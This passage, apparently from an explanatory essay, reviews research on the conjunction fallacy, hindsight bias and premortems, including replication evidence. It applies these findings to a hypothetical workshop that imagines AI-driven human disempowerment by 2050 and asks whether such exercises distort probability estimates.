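De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people judge an alternative past by comparing it with what really happened. As they imagine the alternative in more detail, they notice more differences from the real event, and the alternative seems further from reality. This would not happen with an imagined future, because there is no real event to compare it with. Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) instead attribute the drop to the imagined event losing its novelty, but the novelty ratings in the original experiment did not change with repetition.

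If comparison with reality made the students more sceptical, telling the workshop to treat 2050 as the past would not protect its members, because they would have no actual history to compare with what they imagine.

After imagining future events once, students found negative ones the least plausible and neutral ones the most plausible. This matched what half of them told the experimenters about their next five years, when they expected 18% of their experiences to be negative and 44% to be neutral. After four repetitions, positive, negative and neutral events seemed equally plausible, so repetition may have erased a distinction that fit the students' own expectations.

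The students rated plausibility, and an event can be plausible without being probable. Szpunar and Schacter avoided asking about likelihood because students might have rated almost all of these random encounters as very unlikely, leaving little room to detect a difference. Even after four repetitions, the average rating for future events stayed below the middle of the scale. The experiment gives a reason to worry about teams that keep returning to one frightening scenario, but it doesn't measure how many percentage points the repetition would add to their estimates.

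### Why a fuller story is less probable

People usually make a scenario easier to picture by adding detail, and each detail is something else that has to be true. By the conjunction rule, A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, because every future in which both happen is also a future in which A happens.

Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 how easily people break this rule. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then judged the probability of several statements about her, including these two:

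- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

In one group of undergraduates, 85% rated it more probable that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Linda's description fits a feminist much better than a bank teller, so adding "feminist" makes the statement sound more like her.

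Some people may have read the first statement as "Linda is a bank teller and is not a feminist", in which case their answer would make sense. Tversky and Kahneman reworded it to say that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement. Fewer participants then made the error, but more than half still did.

The same thing happens with forecasts. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension, and this group gave higher estimates on average. A suspension for any reason must be at least as probable as a suspension together with an invasion, but the invasion makes the story more convincing because it supplies a reason for the suspension.

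The table illustrates the rule with the workshop's history and the invented numbers for 2050. It starts with human disempowerment of either kind and adds three details, one at a time. The last number is new and also invented.

| The story so far | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| By 2050 humans have lost effective influence over society to AI systems | 15 |
| They lost it gradually | 10 |
| Most large companies had let AI systems make their everyday management decisions by 2035 | 9 |
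| Around 2045 a parliament tried to undo the changes and failed because nobody in the civil service could run the tax system | 2 |

After the first line, a reader wonders how such a thing could happen and why nobody stopped it. By the last line, the reader has both answers and a memorable scene, so the story is more convincing even though its probability has fallen from 15% to 2%. Critics have raised a similar objection to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025.

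The rule only requires that the full history be no more probable than its ending. A workshop member breaks it if she gives the ending a probability of 5% and the full history 8%. But if she gives the full history 2% and raises her estimate for the ending from 15% before the exercise to 20% afterwards, her answers are consistent with the rule. The increase may still be a mistake, but someone would have to show this in another way.

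An organiser can use the rule as a check by asking members for both probabilities. If they give the full history the higher one, that is a clear sign that they are judging how good the story is. Passing the check offers only limited reassurance, because the story may have raised both estimates.

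## Creeping determinism: why known outcomes look inevitable

Everyone in the 2050 workshop knows that the ending is hypothetical. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports three experiments on what happens when people believe an ending is real. Participants learned the ending from a single sentence and were not asked to explain or picture it.

One of his passages, about 150 words long, described the start of a war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Hastings, the British governor-general, had decided to end the Gurkhas' raids on Bengal. There were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were brave and fought in country that suited their tactics. The British troops had trouble finding them in the mountains and suffered from heat and cold, and all but one of the British commanders had met with minor defeats. The passage stopped before the war ended.

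Fischhoff assigned students at random to five groups. One group read only this passage. The other four also read a last sentence saying how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group. The British won, so three of these four groups read a false report. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been in light of the passage, with the estimates adding up to 100%. The table gives the average estimates in groups of 20 students, with the reported ending in bold.

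| What the students read about the ending | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate, peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | **57.2** | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3 | **38.4** | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 25.7 | 17.0 | **48.0** | 9.9 |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | **27.0** |

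Each group rated the ending it had read about as more probable than the uninformed students did. Fischhoff used the same design with passages about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and about two patients in psychotherapy, and he gave two of the four passages to a second set of students. Across 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened always rated it as more probable than students who had read no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and 22 of the increases were individually significant. The increase for the British victory, 23.4 points, was the largest of the 24 and about twice the average, so this example overstates the typical effect.

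"Inevitable" is also a strong word for these results. Only about 2% of the informed students gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%, and Fischhoff wrote of outcomes that seem "relatively inevitable". He calculated that reporting an outcome roughly doubled its judged odds on average, which would raise a probability from 33% to 50%, or from 10% to 18%.

The odds rose by a larger factor for outcomes that the uninformed students had thought unlikely. This may partly reflect regression to the mean, as in the dispute over childhood memories. If an uninformed group happened to give an unusually low estimate, the informed group's estimate would seem much higher even if being told the outcome had little effect.

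People are not necessarily wrong to judge an outcome more probable once they know it happened, since they can learn something from it about the situation that produced it.

### How the reported ending changed the weight of the facts

The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered to the outcome. Their ratings depended on the ending they had read. The table shows four of the 12 facts in the Gurkha passage. The ratings come from a second set of 80 students, so each average is based on only about 16 people.

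| Fact | No ending | British victory | Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
| The campaign was not glorious | 4.50 | 4.61 | 5.89 |
| The Gurkhas were brave and fought in country that suited them | 5.50 | 4.61 | 4.11 |
| In the mountains it was hard even to find the enemy | 4.39 | 5.72 | 3.72 |

Fischhoff's example is the caution that British officers learned from early defeats. If the British won, those defeats help to explain the victory. Students who had read of a Gurkha victory rated this fact 1.67 points lower than students who had read of a British victory. Their rating was close to that of students who had read no ending. The fact that the campaign was inglorious shows a similar pattern in reverse, because it helps to explain a British failure.

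The other two facts fit less well with backward activation. The Gurkhas' bravery and terrain should help to explain a Gurkha victory, yet students who had read that the Gurkhas won rated this fact lower than any other group. The difficulty of finding the enemy seemed most important to students who had read that the British won. With groups this small, some of these differences could be chance. Fischhoff found that the reported outcome changed which facts seemed important in all six sets of ratings, but his analysis did not test whether students favoured the facts that fit that outcome.

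Students who knew an ending also seem to have searched more widely for reasons. In the two sets where Fischhoff asked about this, they reported relying less on the passage and more on general knowledge than uninformed students did. In his third experiment, informed students also gave more reasons for their answers. Fischhoff suggests that knowing what happened may help people see where to look for reasons and which ones to accept.

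### Trying to ignore the ending

In the second experiment, 80 students read all four passages, each with an ending, and Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still gave higher estimates than people who had never read the ending for 13 of the 16 reported outcomes, which suggests they could not fully disregard it. The average increase was 9.2 points, only a little less than in the first experiment, where he had not asked students to ignore the ending.

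The Gurkha passage was an exception. Uninformed students put the probability of a British victory at 29.4%, and students who were trying to ignore a report of one put it at 29.8%. Across all four endings of the war, the average rise was only about one point. Fischhoff could see no reason for this apart from sampling error. The experiment's design also had a weakness. The uninformed students came from the first experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

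In the third experiment, Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the endings, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed higher probabilities for 14 of the 16 reported outcomes than the experiment's own uninformed group did, by 8.7 points on average. They seem to have assumed that other people would see the situation much as they did.

Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of how much an outcome changes their judgement. He acknowledges that the second experiment could also mean that they notice the influence but can't undo it. Either way, someone who was surprised by an event may later believe that the signs were clear, and so see little reason to change how they make forecasts. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the original article, describes the extreme case as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending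 a surprise-full future".

### Memory, foreseeability and inevitability

A person can be wrong about an earlier forecast, about their ability to forecast, or about the event itself. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research, accordingly divide the bias into three components:

- Memory distortion is a mistake about one's own earlier forecast.
- Foreseeability is the feeling that one could have predicted the outcome, or did.
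- Inevitability is the belief that the circumstances had to produce this outcome, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

Researchers measure memory distortion by recording people's forecasts and later asking them to recall those forecasts. They can measure foreseeability and inevitability with questionnaires. In *Replicating and Extending Upon “Hindsight Bias in Depression”* (Kermani, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2024), participants rate their agreement with statements such as "I knew all along how the situation would turn out" for foreseeability and "Under the given circumstances the outcome of the situation was essentially determined" for inevitability.

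Fischhoff's first experiment comes closest to measuring inevitability, because he asked how probable the circumstances had made each ending. In 1972, he and Ruth Beyth studied memory. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same students tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

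*I Knew This Would Happen*, by Schwarz and Bhanot, reports the same kind of distortion. In January 2025, just before Donald Trump's second inauguration, 1,000 people estimated how likely various political events were in his first 100 days. In May, 668 of them tried to recall their estimates, and the recalled estimates had shifted towards what happened. Some of these people, chosen at random, first had to report whether each event had occurred, and their recalled estimates shifted further. Everyone had lived through the same 100 days, so the extra shift probably came from thinking about the outcome just before trying to remember.

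People may remember how their expectations changed but get the timing wrong. In 2009 Fessel, Epstude and Roese had participants repeatedly estimate the likelihood of an outcome while watching or reading about a sequence of events. After learning the result, the participants tried to reproduce their earlier estimates. According to Roese and Vohs, they recalled the pattern of rises quite accurately but placed each rise earlier than it had happened. In one experiment the sequence lasted less than a minute, so the error can occur without a long delay, although other studies have found that hindsight bias grows with time.

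The components can also move in opposite directions. Someone who loses a job may decide that the company's finances made the dismissal inevitable, and also that they could never have seen it coming. The second belief protects them from blame. Roese and Vohs use this motive to explain why some studies find less hindsight bias after bad outcomes and others find more. People tend to deny that they could have foreseen a setback they had some control over, but bystanders have no such reason. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election for prime minister, for example, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents.

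Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024) describe a proposal that people adjust how inevitable and foreseeable an undesirable outcome seems, to feel better about it. A defeat, for example, may be easier to accept if people believe nothing could have prevented it.

Roese and Vohs arrange the three components as levels, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top. They expect anything that increases foreseeability to tend to increase inevitability too, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that the evidence for this arrangement is sparse. The distinction between the components is useful even without the hierarchy, because the workshop's members may have made no forecast to misremember but could still come to think that present conditions lead to the assigned ending. It is a separate question whether an ending they only suppose can have this effect.

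### The search for a cause

Fischhoff thought that people combine an outcome with what they already know so naturally that they may not notice any change in their thinking. He also suggested that they may work backwards from the outcome to the situation before it. He compared this to solving a maze backwards, which can hide where someone starting at the entrance might have got lost.

The psychologists Nestler, Blank and von Collani set out a more detailed account of the process, causal model theory, in 2008. The theory holds that a person who learns an outcome looks for possible causes, in the description of the event or in memory, and judges whether they explain it. If one of them does, the outcome comes to seem more inevitable. On this account, creeping determinism closely resembles the explanation effect, except that nobody has asked the person for an explanation.

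Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie had already tested in 1991 whether the cause given for an outcome affects hindsight bias, using Fischhoff's basic design. Some readers learned that the British had won because their troops were tightly disciplined. Others learned that an unexpected downpour in the dry season had changed the character of the fight. Readers given the discipline explanation showed as much hindsight bias as those told only of the victory, but readers given the downpour explanation showed none.

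This result supports the theory, because a sudden storm could have helped either side and so does not connect the victory to the situation before it. The result is also what careful reasoning should produce, because a victory decided by a freak storm is weak evidence of how strong the British position was beforehand.

Nestler and his co-authors then tested whether making sense of an outcome takes effort by keeping some participants mentally busy while they read. Participants who could concentrate judged the reported outcome more probable and more necessary than did either the busy participants or people who had not learned the outcome. A further experiment suggested that busy participants could still think of possible causes but had trouble judging whether those causes explained the outcome. This counts against the idea that the whole process is effortless, although people may make the effort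 without realising that it changes their judgement.

Fischhoff's passages contain so many facts that readers can find a cause for almost any ending. Psychologists at Northeastern University therefore reduced the material to a few sentences. In one story, the Hutu and the Tutsi began a battle in 1952 and the Hutu won. Some students also read a possible explanation for the victory, that Hutu troops had shown superior discipline in 90% of earlier battles. Others read a fact that could not explain it, that the Hutu had begun the day by travelling west in 90% of earlier battles. The students estimated the chance of the outcome as though they did not know it. The table gives the averages for four such stories, with 25 students in each group.

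| Extra information | Did not know the outcome | Knew the outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 53.7 | 0.5 |
| A fact that could explain the outcome | 60.3 | 68.8 | 8.5 |
| An irrelevant fact | 48.4 | 55.2 | 6.8 |

Only the 8.5-point increase was significant, and the researchers concluded that people need a causal link to show hindsight bias. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. The increase was nearly as large with an irrelevant fact as with a relevant one, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the two really differ. Estimates hardly changed when students had no extra information, but in a second experiment with the outcomes reversed, the corresponding increase was 7.6 points, which was not significant either but was about the same size as the significant increase of 8.5 points.

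Koehler claims that treating an outcome as true is enough to raise confidence in it, whereas causal model theory implies that the person also has to find a cause. The results of the Northeastern experiments fit causal model theory better, but their groups of 25 were too small to rule out a modest effect of the outcome alone.

Their clearest result concerned outcomes that the available cause could not explain. Students who read about the Hutu's superior discipline and then learned that the Hutu had lost put the chance of a loss at 39.3% on average. Those who read about the discipline but not the outcome put it at 56.0%. Knowing the outcome made it seem less likely, which psychologists call reverse hindsight bias. But the 56.0% is puzzling, because superior discipline should have made a loss look less likely than a victory.

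Oeberst, von der Beck and Nestler (2014), in *Reading about explanations enhances perceptions of inevitability and foreseeability*, used a different method to separate the effect of explanation from the effect of knowing the outcome. Their German and Vietnamese participants already knew about the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. Some read the Wikipedia article on the power plant as it stood before the disaster, while others read the version from eight weeks after it began, which discussed the causes. Those who read the later version thought the disaster more inevitable and more foreseeable. Both groups knew the outcome, so that knowledge alone can't explain the difference.

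But the later article also contained facts that the earlier one lacked, so some of its readers may have changed their opinion because they learned about the plant's weaknesses. The questions about inevitability were also a weak measure, especially in the Vietnamese sample, where people's answers to the different questions agreed poorly.

If people do look for a cause, a clear and well-told account should increase hindsight bias, and Roese and Vohs report that better stories tend to do so. They also describe a 2006 experiment in which participants learned about a road accident either from a computer animation or from text and a diagram. The animation more than doubled the bias, measured by how inevitable the accident seemed. A workshop that turned its history into a short film might affect viewers similarly, if people respond to imagined events as they do to real ones.

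The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave another reason why finding a cause can make an outcome seem more inevitable than it was. People looking ahead can appreciate that many causes could combine to produce many outcomes, but when they look back, they concentrate on what caused the outcome that occurred and may forget that the same causes could have led to a different one. For example, British officers who learned caution from their defeats could still have lost the war or settled for a stalemate.

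### How well the experiments replicate

The online replication atlas kept by the open-science organisation FORRT lists one successful and two failed replications for Fischhoff's article, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The studies need closer comparison before this count means much.

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment closely with 890 participants and found hindsight bias with an average effect of d = 0.60. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. With an effect this large, there is about a 66% chance that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome would give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

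Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. They had registered their plan in advance, which limits the freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. An exploratory analysis combining all their comparisons gave d = 0.12, which corresponds to about 53% in the same comparison of two people. Their confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.37, but such an interval would normally be centred on the estimate, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. If the interval is right, it excludes zero, and the Brazilian data contain a small effect.

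FORRT lists the other failed replication under Pinto (2024). Like Seda and colleagues' study, it examined depressive symptoms, and its main result matches a sentence in their abstract almost word for word, so the two records may describe the same data. If they do, the atlas contains only one failure, and the larger of two independent replications succeeded.

The smaller sample probably doesn't explain why the Brazilian study found so much less bias. If its participants were evenly divided between one uninformed group and four informed groups, each group had about 86 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.60 about 97% of the time, but an effect of 0.30 only about half the time, so the study could easily have missed a moderate bias in any single comparison.

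Culture is not an obvious explanation either. Roese and Vohs cite evidence of hindsight bias in people around the world, and Oeberst and her co-authors found no significant difference between German and Vietnamese readers. Participants in the two replications may have engaged differently with the task. Both replications told participants to answer as though they did not know the outcome, so people who followed this instruction more successfully would show less bias. People who skimmed the passages might also show less, because they would not stop to work out why the war had ended as it did. This would fit causal model theory, but it is speculation about the Brazilian sample.

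*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies from the wider research and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17, or a d of about 0.35 if the groups are of equal size. This falls between the effects found in the two replications. Studies that used almanac questions, such as the length of a river, could produce unusually large effects, so the average for historical passages may be lower. The overall average may also be too high if researchers did not publish studies that found no effect.

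Both replications are of Fischhoff's second experiment, in which the Gurkha passage had almost no effect even in 1975. Neither repeats the first experiment, where the estimate for a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. On the available evidence, learning an outcome usually makes it seem somewhat more likely, but that 23-point rise is a poor guide to the typical size of the effect.

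## Premortems and outcomes that are only supposed

The students who read about the Gurkha war believed the ending they were given, while people in a premortem or the 2050 workshop only suppose theirs. People might treat a supposed ending much like a known one, or they might find it easier to keep out of their estimates.

### Learning a result and supposing it

In *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) compared people who knew a result with people who only supposed it. Everyone read how several scientific experiments worked. Some learned what the experiments had found, while others considered the same findings as hypothetical results. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues explain in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (2023) that the people who knew the findings were less surprised by them and thought a repeat of each experiment was more likely to give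 the same result.

In 2021 Chen and colleagues used 608 people to closely replicate Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment and again found a difference, averaging d = 0.40. With a difference that size, someone who knows a result has about a 61% chance of rating it higher than someone who only supposes it.

The two groups had no obvious reason to disagree about a repeat of the experiment. Suppose a doctor says before a drug trial, "If the drug works in this trial, there is a 60% chance it will work in the next one." If she then learns that the drug worked, she should still say 60%, because she had already assumed that result when she gave her first answer. If she now says 70%, and has learned nothing else, at least one of her answers is wrong. Similarly, people who only suppose a result may underestimate how far it would generalise, or people who know it may overestimate this, and the experiment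 can't show which.

Knowing a result therefore seems to have a larger effect than supposing it. Supposing may still have an effect that this comparison could not detect, because both groups had the result in mind when they answered. The students who explained a Miami win knew that the game had not been played yet, and their predictions still moved towards Miami.

How people engage with a supposed result may matter more than whether it is real. Munnich and colleagues had 112 online workers read about four psychological studies, such as one on whether watching more television at a young age affects the risk of language delay. One group explained why a study might have had a certain result, without knowing that it was the actual one. A second group learned the result and explained it, and a third read the result together with a ready-made explanation. Everyone then explained how the opposite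 result could have occurred, and rated their surprise at the actual result and the chance that a repeat of the study would confirm it.

The people who did not know the results were the most surprised on average in all four studies, but the difference was significant in only one. Their ratings of a repeat did not differ reliably from anyone else's. When 166 psychology students did the same tasks, their surprise ratings did not differ reliably, and their ratings of a repeat differed significantly for one study. Across both groups, two of the 16 comparisons were significant.

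Once people have explained a result, it may make little difference whether they think it really happened. That would be a problem for the workshop, because its members spend two hours explaining. Munnich and colleagues suggest instead that explaining the opposite result straight afterwards may have removed the bias. The experiments can't separate these possibilities. The first had about 37 people per group and the second 55, so they could also have missed a difference as large as the one Chen and colleagues found.

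Hindsight bias may also be less general than psychologists have assumed. Blank and colleagues drew this conclusion in a 2026 article quoted by Rubin, who writes about research methods. They tested whether researchers who register their predictions in advance are less prone to see their results as expected all along, and found no support for the idea.

### A later date or a certain outcome

When the leader of a premortem announces that the project has failed, the team has to imagine both a later date and a definite result. Either could change how people think.

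The date alone seems to have little effect on judged probability. In a footnote to his 1975 article, Fischhoff mentions five experiments in which it made no difference to people's estimates whether possible outcomes lay in the past or the future. This mattered for his own experiment because even the uninformed students knew that the war had ended long ago, which might by itself have made them think as people do in hindsight. For the workshop, the finding suggests that the words "the year is 2050" would not by themselves raise anyone's estimate of human disempowerment, and that any rise would have to come from the announcement that humans have lost control.

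The date may still affect which causes people think of. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* asked people to imagine themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. It concluded that the stability of the causes people give shifts over time. Ability is a more stable cause than a bad night's sleep.

Klein's 2007 article on the premortem cites a single study, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). The study examined whether an event is in the past or the future and whether it is certain, and found that only certainty mattered. According to Collins, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen.

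Klein misstated this result when he wrote that prospective hindsight increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Mitchell and her co-authors did not assess the quality of the reasons. If someone who would otherwise have listed 10 reasons lists 13, the extra three may include the one that later causes the project to fail, or they may be far-fetched. To support Klein's version, researchers would have to compare people's reasons with what went wrong.

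Certainty plausibly lengthens the list because someone asked why a plan might fail can give two reasons and add that it will probably work, while someone told that it did fail has to keep looking until the failure makes sense. But the longer list, like the workshop's history, is not evidence of how likely the outcome is.

Premortems also don't always produce more reasons. When 72 people from university organisations evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, those who did a premortem gave about as many reasons as those who worked through a worst-case scenario. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem did produce more. In both cases the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, so counting them may not capture everything a premortem changes.

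### What a premortem does to confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students use one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during a swine flu (H1N1) outbreak. Collins reports that students who imagined that the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons.

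The students who listed only cons are the most useful comparison. They also looked for weaknesses, but nobody told them that the plan had failed, and their confidence fell less. Looking for weaknesses therefore can't account for the whole drop in the premortem group. Veinott and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the combination of treating failure as certain and focusing on the reasons for it. Klein himself was one of the researchers, so independent replications would be especially valuable.

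The students then suggested improvements to the plan, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. That group had also lost the most confidence earlier, so it had more room to recover. A manager who measures confidence right after the team lists failures may therefore get a much lower figure than one who waits until the team has repaired the plan.

If supposing failure lowers confidence, supposing success might raise it. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested this with 53 students. The students imagined an email from their university's computing department saying that there might have been a security breach and that they had five days to change their password or lose network access. They rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100. Some then imagined that the plan had completely failed, others imagined that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task.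 Everyone then rated their confidence again.

The students who imagined failure lost more confidence than the others, and the difference was large (d = 0.81). Those who imagined success did not differ reliably from those who did the unrelated task. With about 18 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise. It may also be that people who read a plan already suppose it will work, so telling them to suppose this changes little. In that case, a premortem works by making people consider an outcome they would otherwise have neglected.

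In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no reliable difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did it in a group. The sample is too small to show that the two are equally effective.

The largest set of experiments appears in *Problems with Premortems*, a conference poster by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021). The poster describes three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. In the main studies, 937 people made predictions about basketball playoffs, 708 made predictions in fantasy football, and 615 set themselves a health goal. In the pilot, 85 people predicted how many anagrams they would solve.

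After making a prediction or setting a goal, some participants imagined that it had gone badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Participants also had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing their prediction.

The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good outcome. But, as in Carroll's election study, we can't tell from that comparison alone how far either group's confidence moved. People who did a premortem also blamed the imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to act on what they had thought of.

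Blaming luck is sometimes reasonable. Someone who predicts basketball results has no influence on the games, and a good forecast can fail because a star player gets injured. Luck is a less convincing excuse for someone who expects to miss their own health goal. Blaming luck also makes a premortem less useful, because it gives the team nothing to fix in the plan.

Klein's procedure may partly prevent this, because a project manager has to repair the plan. The participants in these studies worked for themselves, without such a manager. Still, the members of the 2050 workshop could show the same tendency. If they worked for AI companies, they might write a history in which foreign rivals and slow governments caused the loss of human control, and leave out their own employers' decisions.

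### Do premortem teams find the right risks?

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff's *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2016) comes closer to testing the claim that Klein attributed to Mitchell. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six, and each team received training in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in an engineering plan and recommend changes to it. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off a warhead near its target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

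A panel of senior faculty scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. A risk that scored above 70 on both counted as a "quality risk". The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and also proposed more effective changes to the plan.

The researchers had taken the torpedo plan from a historical case in which planners had missed some serious risks. The premortem teams were also better at finding these risks. This is stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because the risks had caught out real planners as well as seeming plausible to a panel. But it comes from a single case, and the 101 participants can have formed only 17 to 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique, so a few unusually good teams could have affected the result considerably.

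Teams may also have performed better because a premortem makes it easier to disagree. Gallop and his co-authors think it counteracts deliberate ignorance, where people avoid finding out what they would rather not know, and brings out different points of view. Klein's examples from practice fit this explanation. In one, a team was developing algorithms for military staff who plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.

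In Klein's other example, a research team held a 90-minute meeting to start a project without anyone mentioning an upcoming corporate review. The premortem then revealed that there would not be enough time to prepare a business case before the review, and the project manager changed the plan.

In both examples, the premortem led someone to share information that the rest of the team needed. Hearing that the algorithms won't run on the laptops is a good reason to lose confidence in the plan, and adopting the shortcut is a good reason to regain it. The students who assessed the lockdown plan probably had little such private information. Their loss of confidence more likely came from the reasons they thought up and the instruction to suppose the plan had failed.

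In one field test of premortems, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six short exercises, half planned with a premortem and half with a standard military method. After a premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and they didn't need more time to plan or carry out the exercises. These results are a more direct sign of usefulness than a change in confidence, although a short field exercise is very different from a project that lasts for years.

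### When lower confidence is an improvement

A premortem makes failure the focal outcome. If people then judge failure more probable, they must judge success less probable to be consistent. This brings them closer to the truth only if they were too confident of success before.

The size of the drop also matters. Suppose a premortem always lowers a team's confidence by 15 percentage points, and 60% of such plans succeed. The table shows what would happen to four teams. All the numbers are invented.

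| Team | Confidence before | Confidence after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very overconfident | 85% | 70% | 25 points | 10 points |
| Slightly overconfident | 65% | 50% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Correct | 60% | 45% | 0 points | 15 points |
| Underconfident | 50% | 35% | 10 points | 25 points |

Only the very overconfident team ends up with a better estimate. The slightly overconfident team lowers its estimate too far. A drop reduces the error only if it is less than twice the original overconfidence, so a 15-point drop helps only a team that started more than 7.5 points too high.

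There are good reasons to expect project teams to be overconfident. Keysor and colleagues cite 1994 research in which people underestimated how long tasks would take them. Klein recommends the premortem partly for people who have invested so much in a project that they want to press on regardless of the dangers. Even a crude push towards pessimism may help overconfident teams on average.

But a fall in confidence doesn't show that a particular team was overconfident. If students lower their confidence in a lockdown plan from 80 to 60, the plan may still have had a 90% chance of working. To show that premortems improve judgement, researchers would need to collect forecasts for many plans, with and without a premortem, and compare the forecasts with how many plans succeeded.

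In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, an essay on how people learn from history, Fischhoff drew on Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability. He expected that dwelling on failures would make them seem disproportionately common in the past, and perhaps in the future. He accepted that studying failures has a legitimate purpose, because people have to explain what went wrong to avoid it next time.

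He also pointed out that any fallible way of making decisions produces errors in both directions. A welfare office that sometimes pays people who aren't entitled to benefits will also refuse some people who are, but the public hears mostly about the cheaters. Similarly, managers at a company that runs a premortem before every decision would notice the approved projects that failed but rarely find out which rejected projects would have succeeded. They could come to believe that the exercise improves their judgement even if it had made them too cautious.

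A company can avoid much of this problem by separating the list of risks from the estimate. It can use the premortem to repair the plan, and base its estimate of success on how often similar plans have worked and on any new facts that came up, such as someone revealing that the software won't run on the laptops. The estimate shouldn't fall just because people feel gloomy after an hour of explaining failure.

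For human disempowerment by AI, there is no set of similar cases to show whether people start out too optimistic or too pessimistic. Suppose the true probability were 15%, as in the invented example of 100 futures, and the workshop raised everyone's estimate by five points. A member who came in at 1% because she had never thought about the subject would leave at 6%, which is closer to the truth, but a colleague who had worked on such scenarios for months would move further away, from 40% to 45%.

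## When a higher probability is an error and when it is learning

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050 against what happened. If the workshop's members leave with a higher estimate of the probability of human disempowerment, the only way to judge the change is by how it came about.

The case for calling the higher probability an error is that a probability should change only when new evidence arrives, and the organiser's choice of ending is not evidence. If the members learned nothing else in those two hours, they should leave with the estimates they brought.

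The football experiment supports this argument, because students who explained opposite results gave average forecasts about nine points apart. If explaining had only helped them understand the statistics better, their forecasts should have moved closer together.

People can learn without new information because they haven't thought through everything they know. A chess player who studies a position for ten minutes gets no new information about where the pieces are, but she may have good reason to change her mind about who is winning. Similarly, a workshop member may never have considered that a government might pay less attention to voters once it no longer depends on taxing their wages. If she notices this route to disempowerment, she has a reason to revise her estimate.

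*Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life*, by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, describes experiments in which people learned this way. In one, participants studied eight robots in two groups. Body shape separated the groups with some exceptions, while foot shape separated them perfectly. Participants who had to explain why each robot belonged to its group were more likely to notice the pattern in the feet, although everyone saw the same robots and nobody received feedback on their explanations.

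In another experiment, people imagined a narrow cup and a wide cup filled with water to the same height. Only 18.8% correctly said that the narrow cup has to tilt further before the water pours out. When they tilted empty cups with their eyes closed, all of them tilted the narrow one further, so they knew something about pouring water that they could not put into words.

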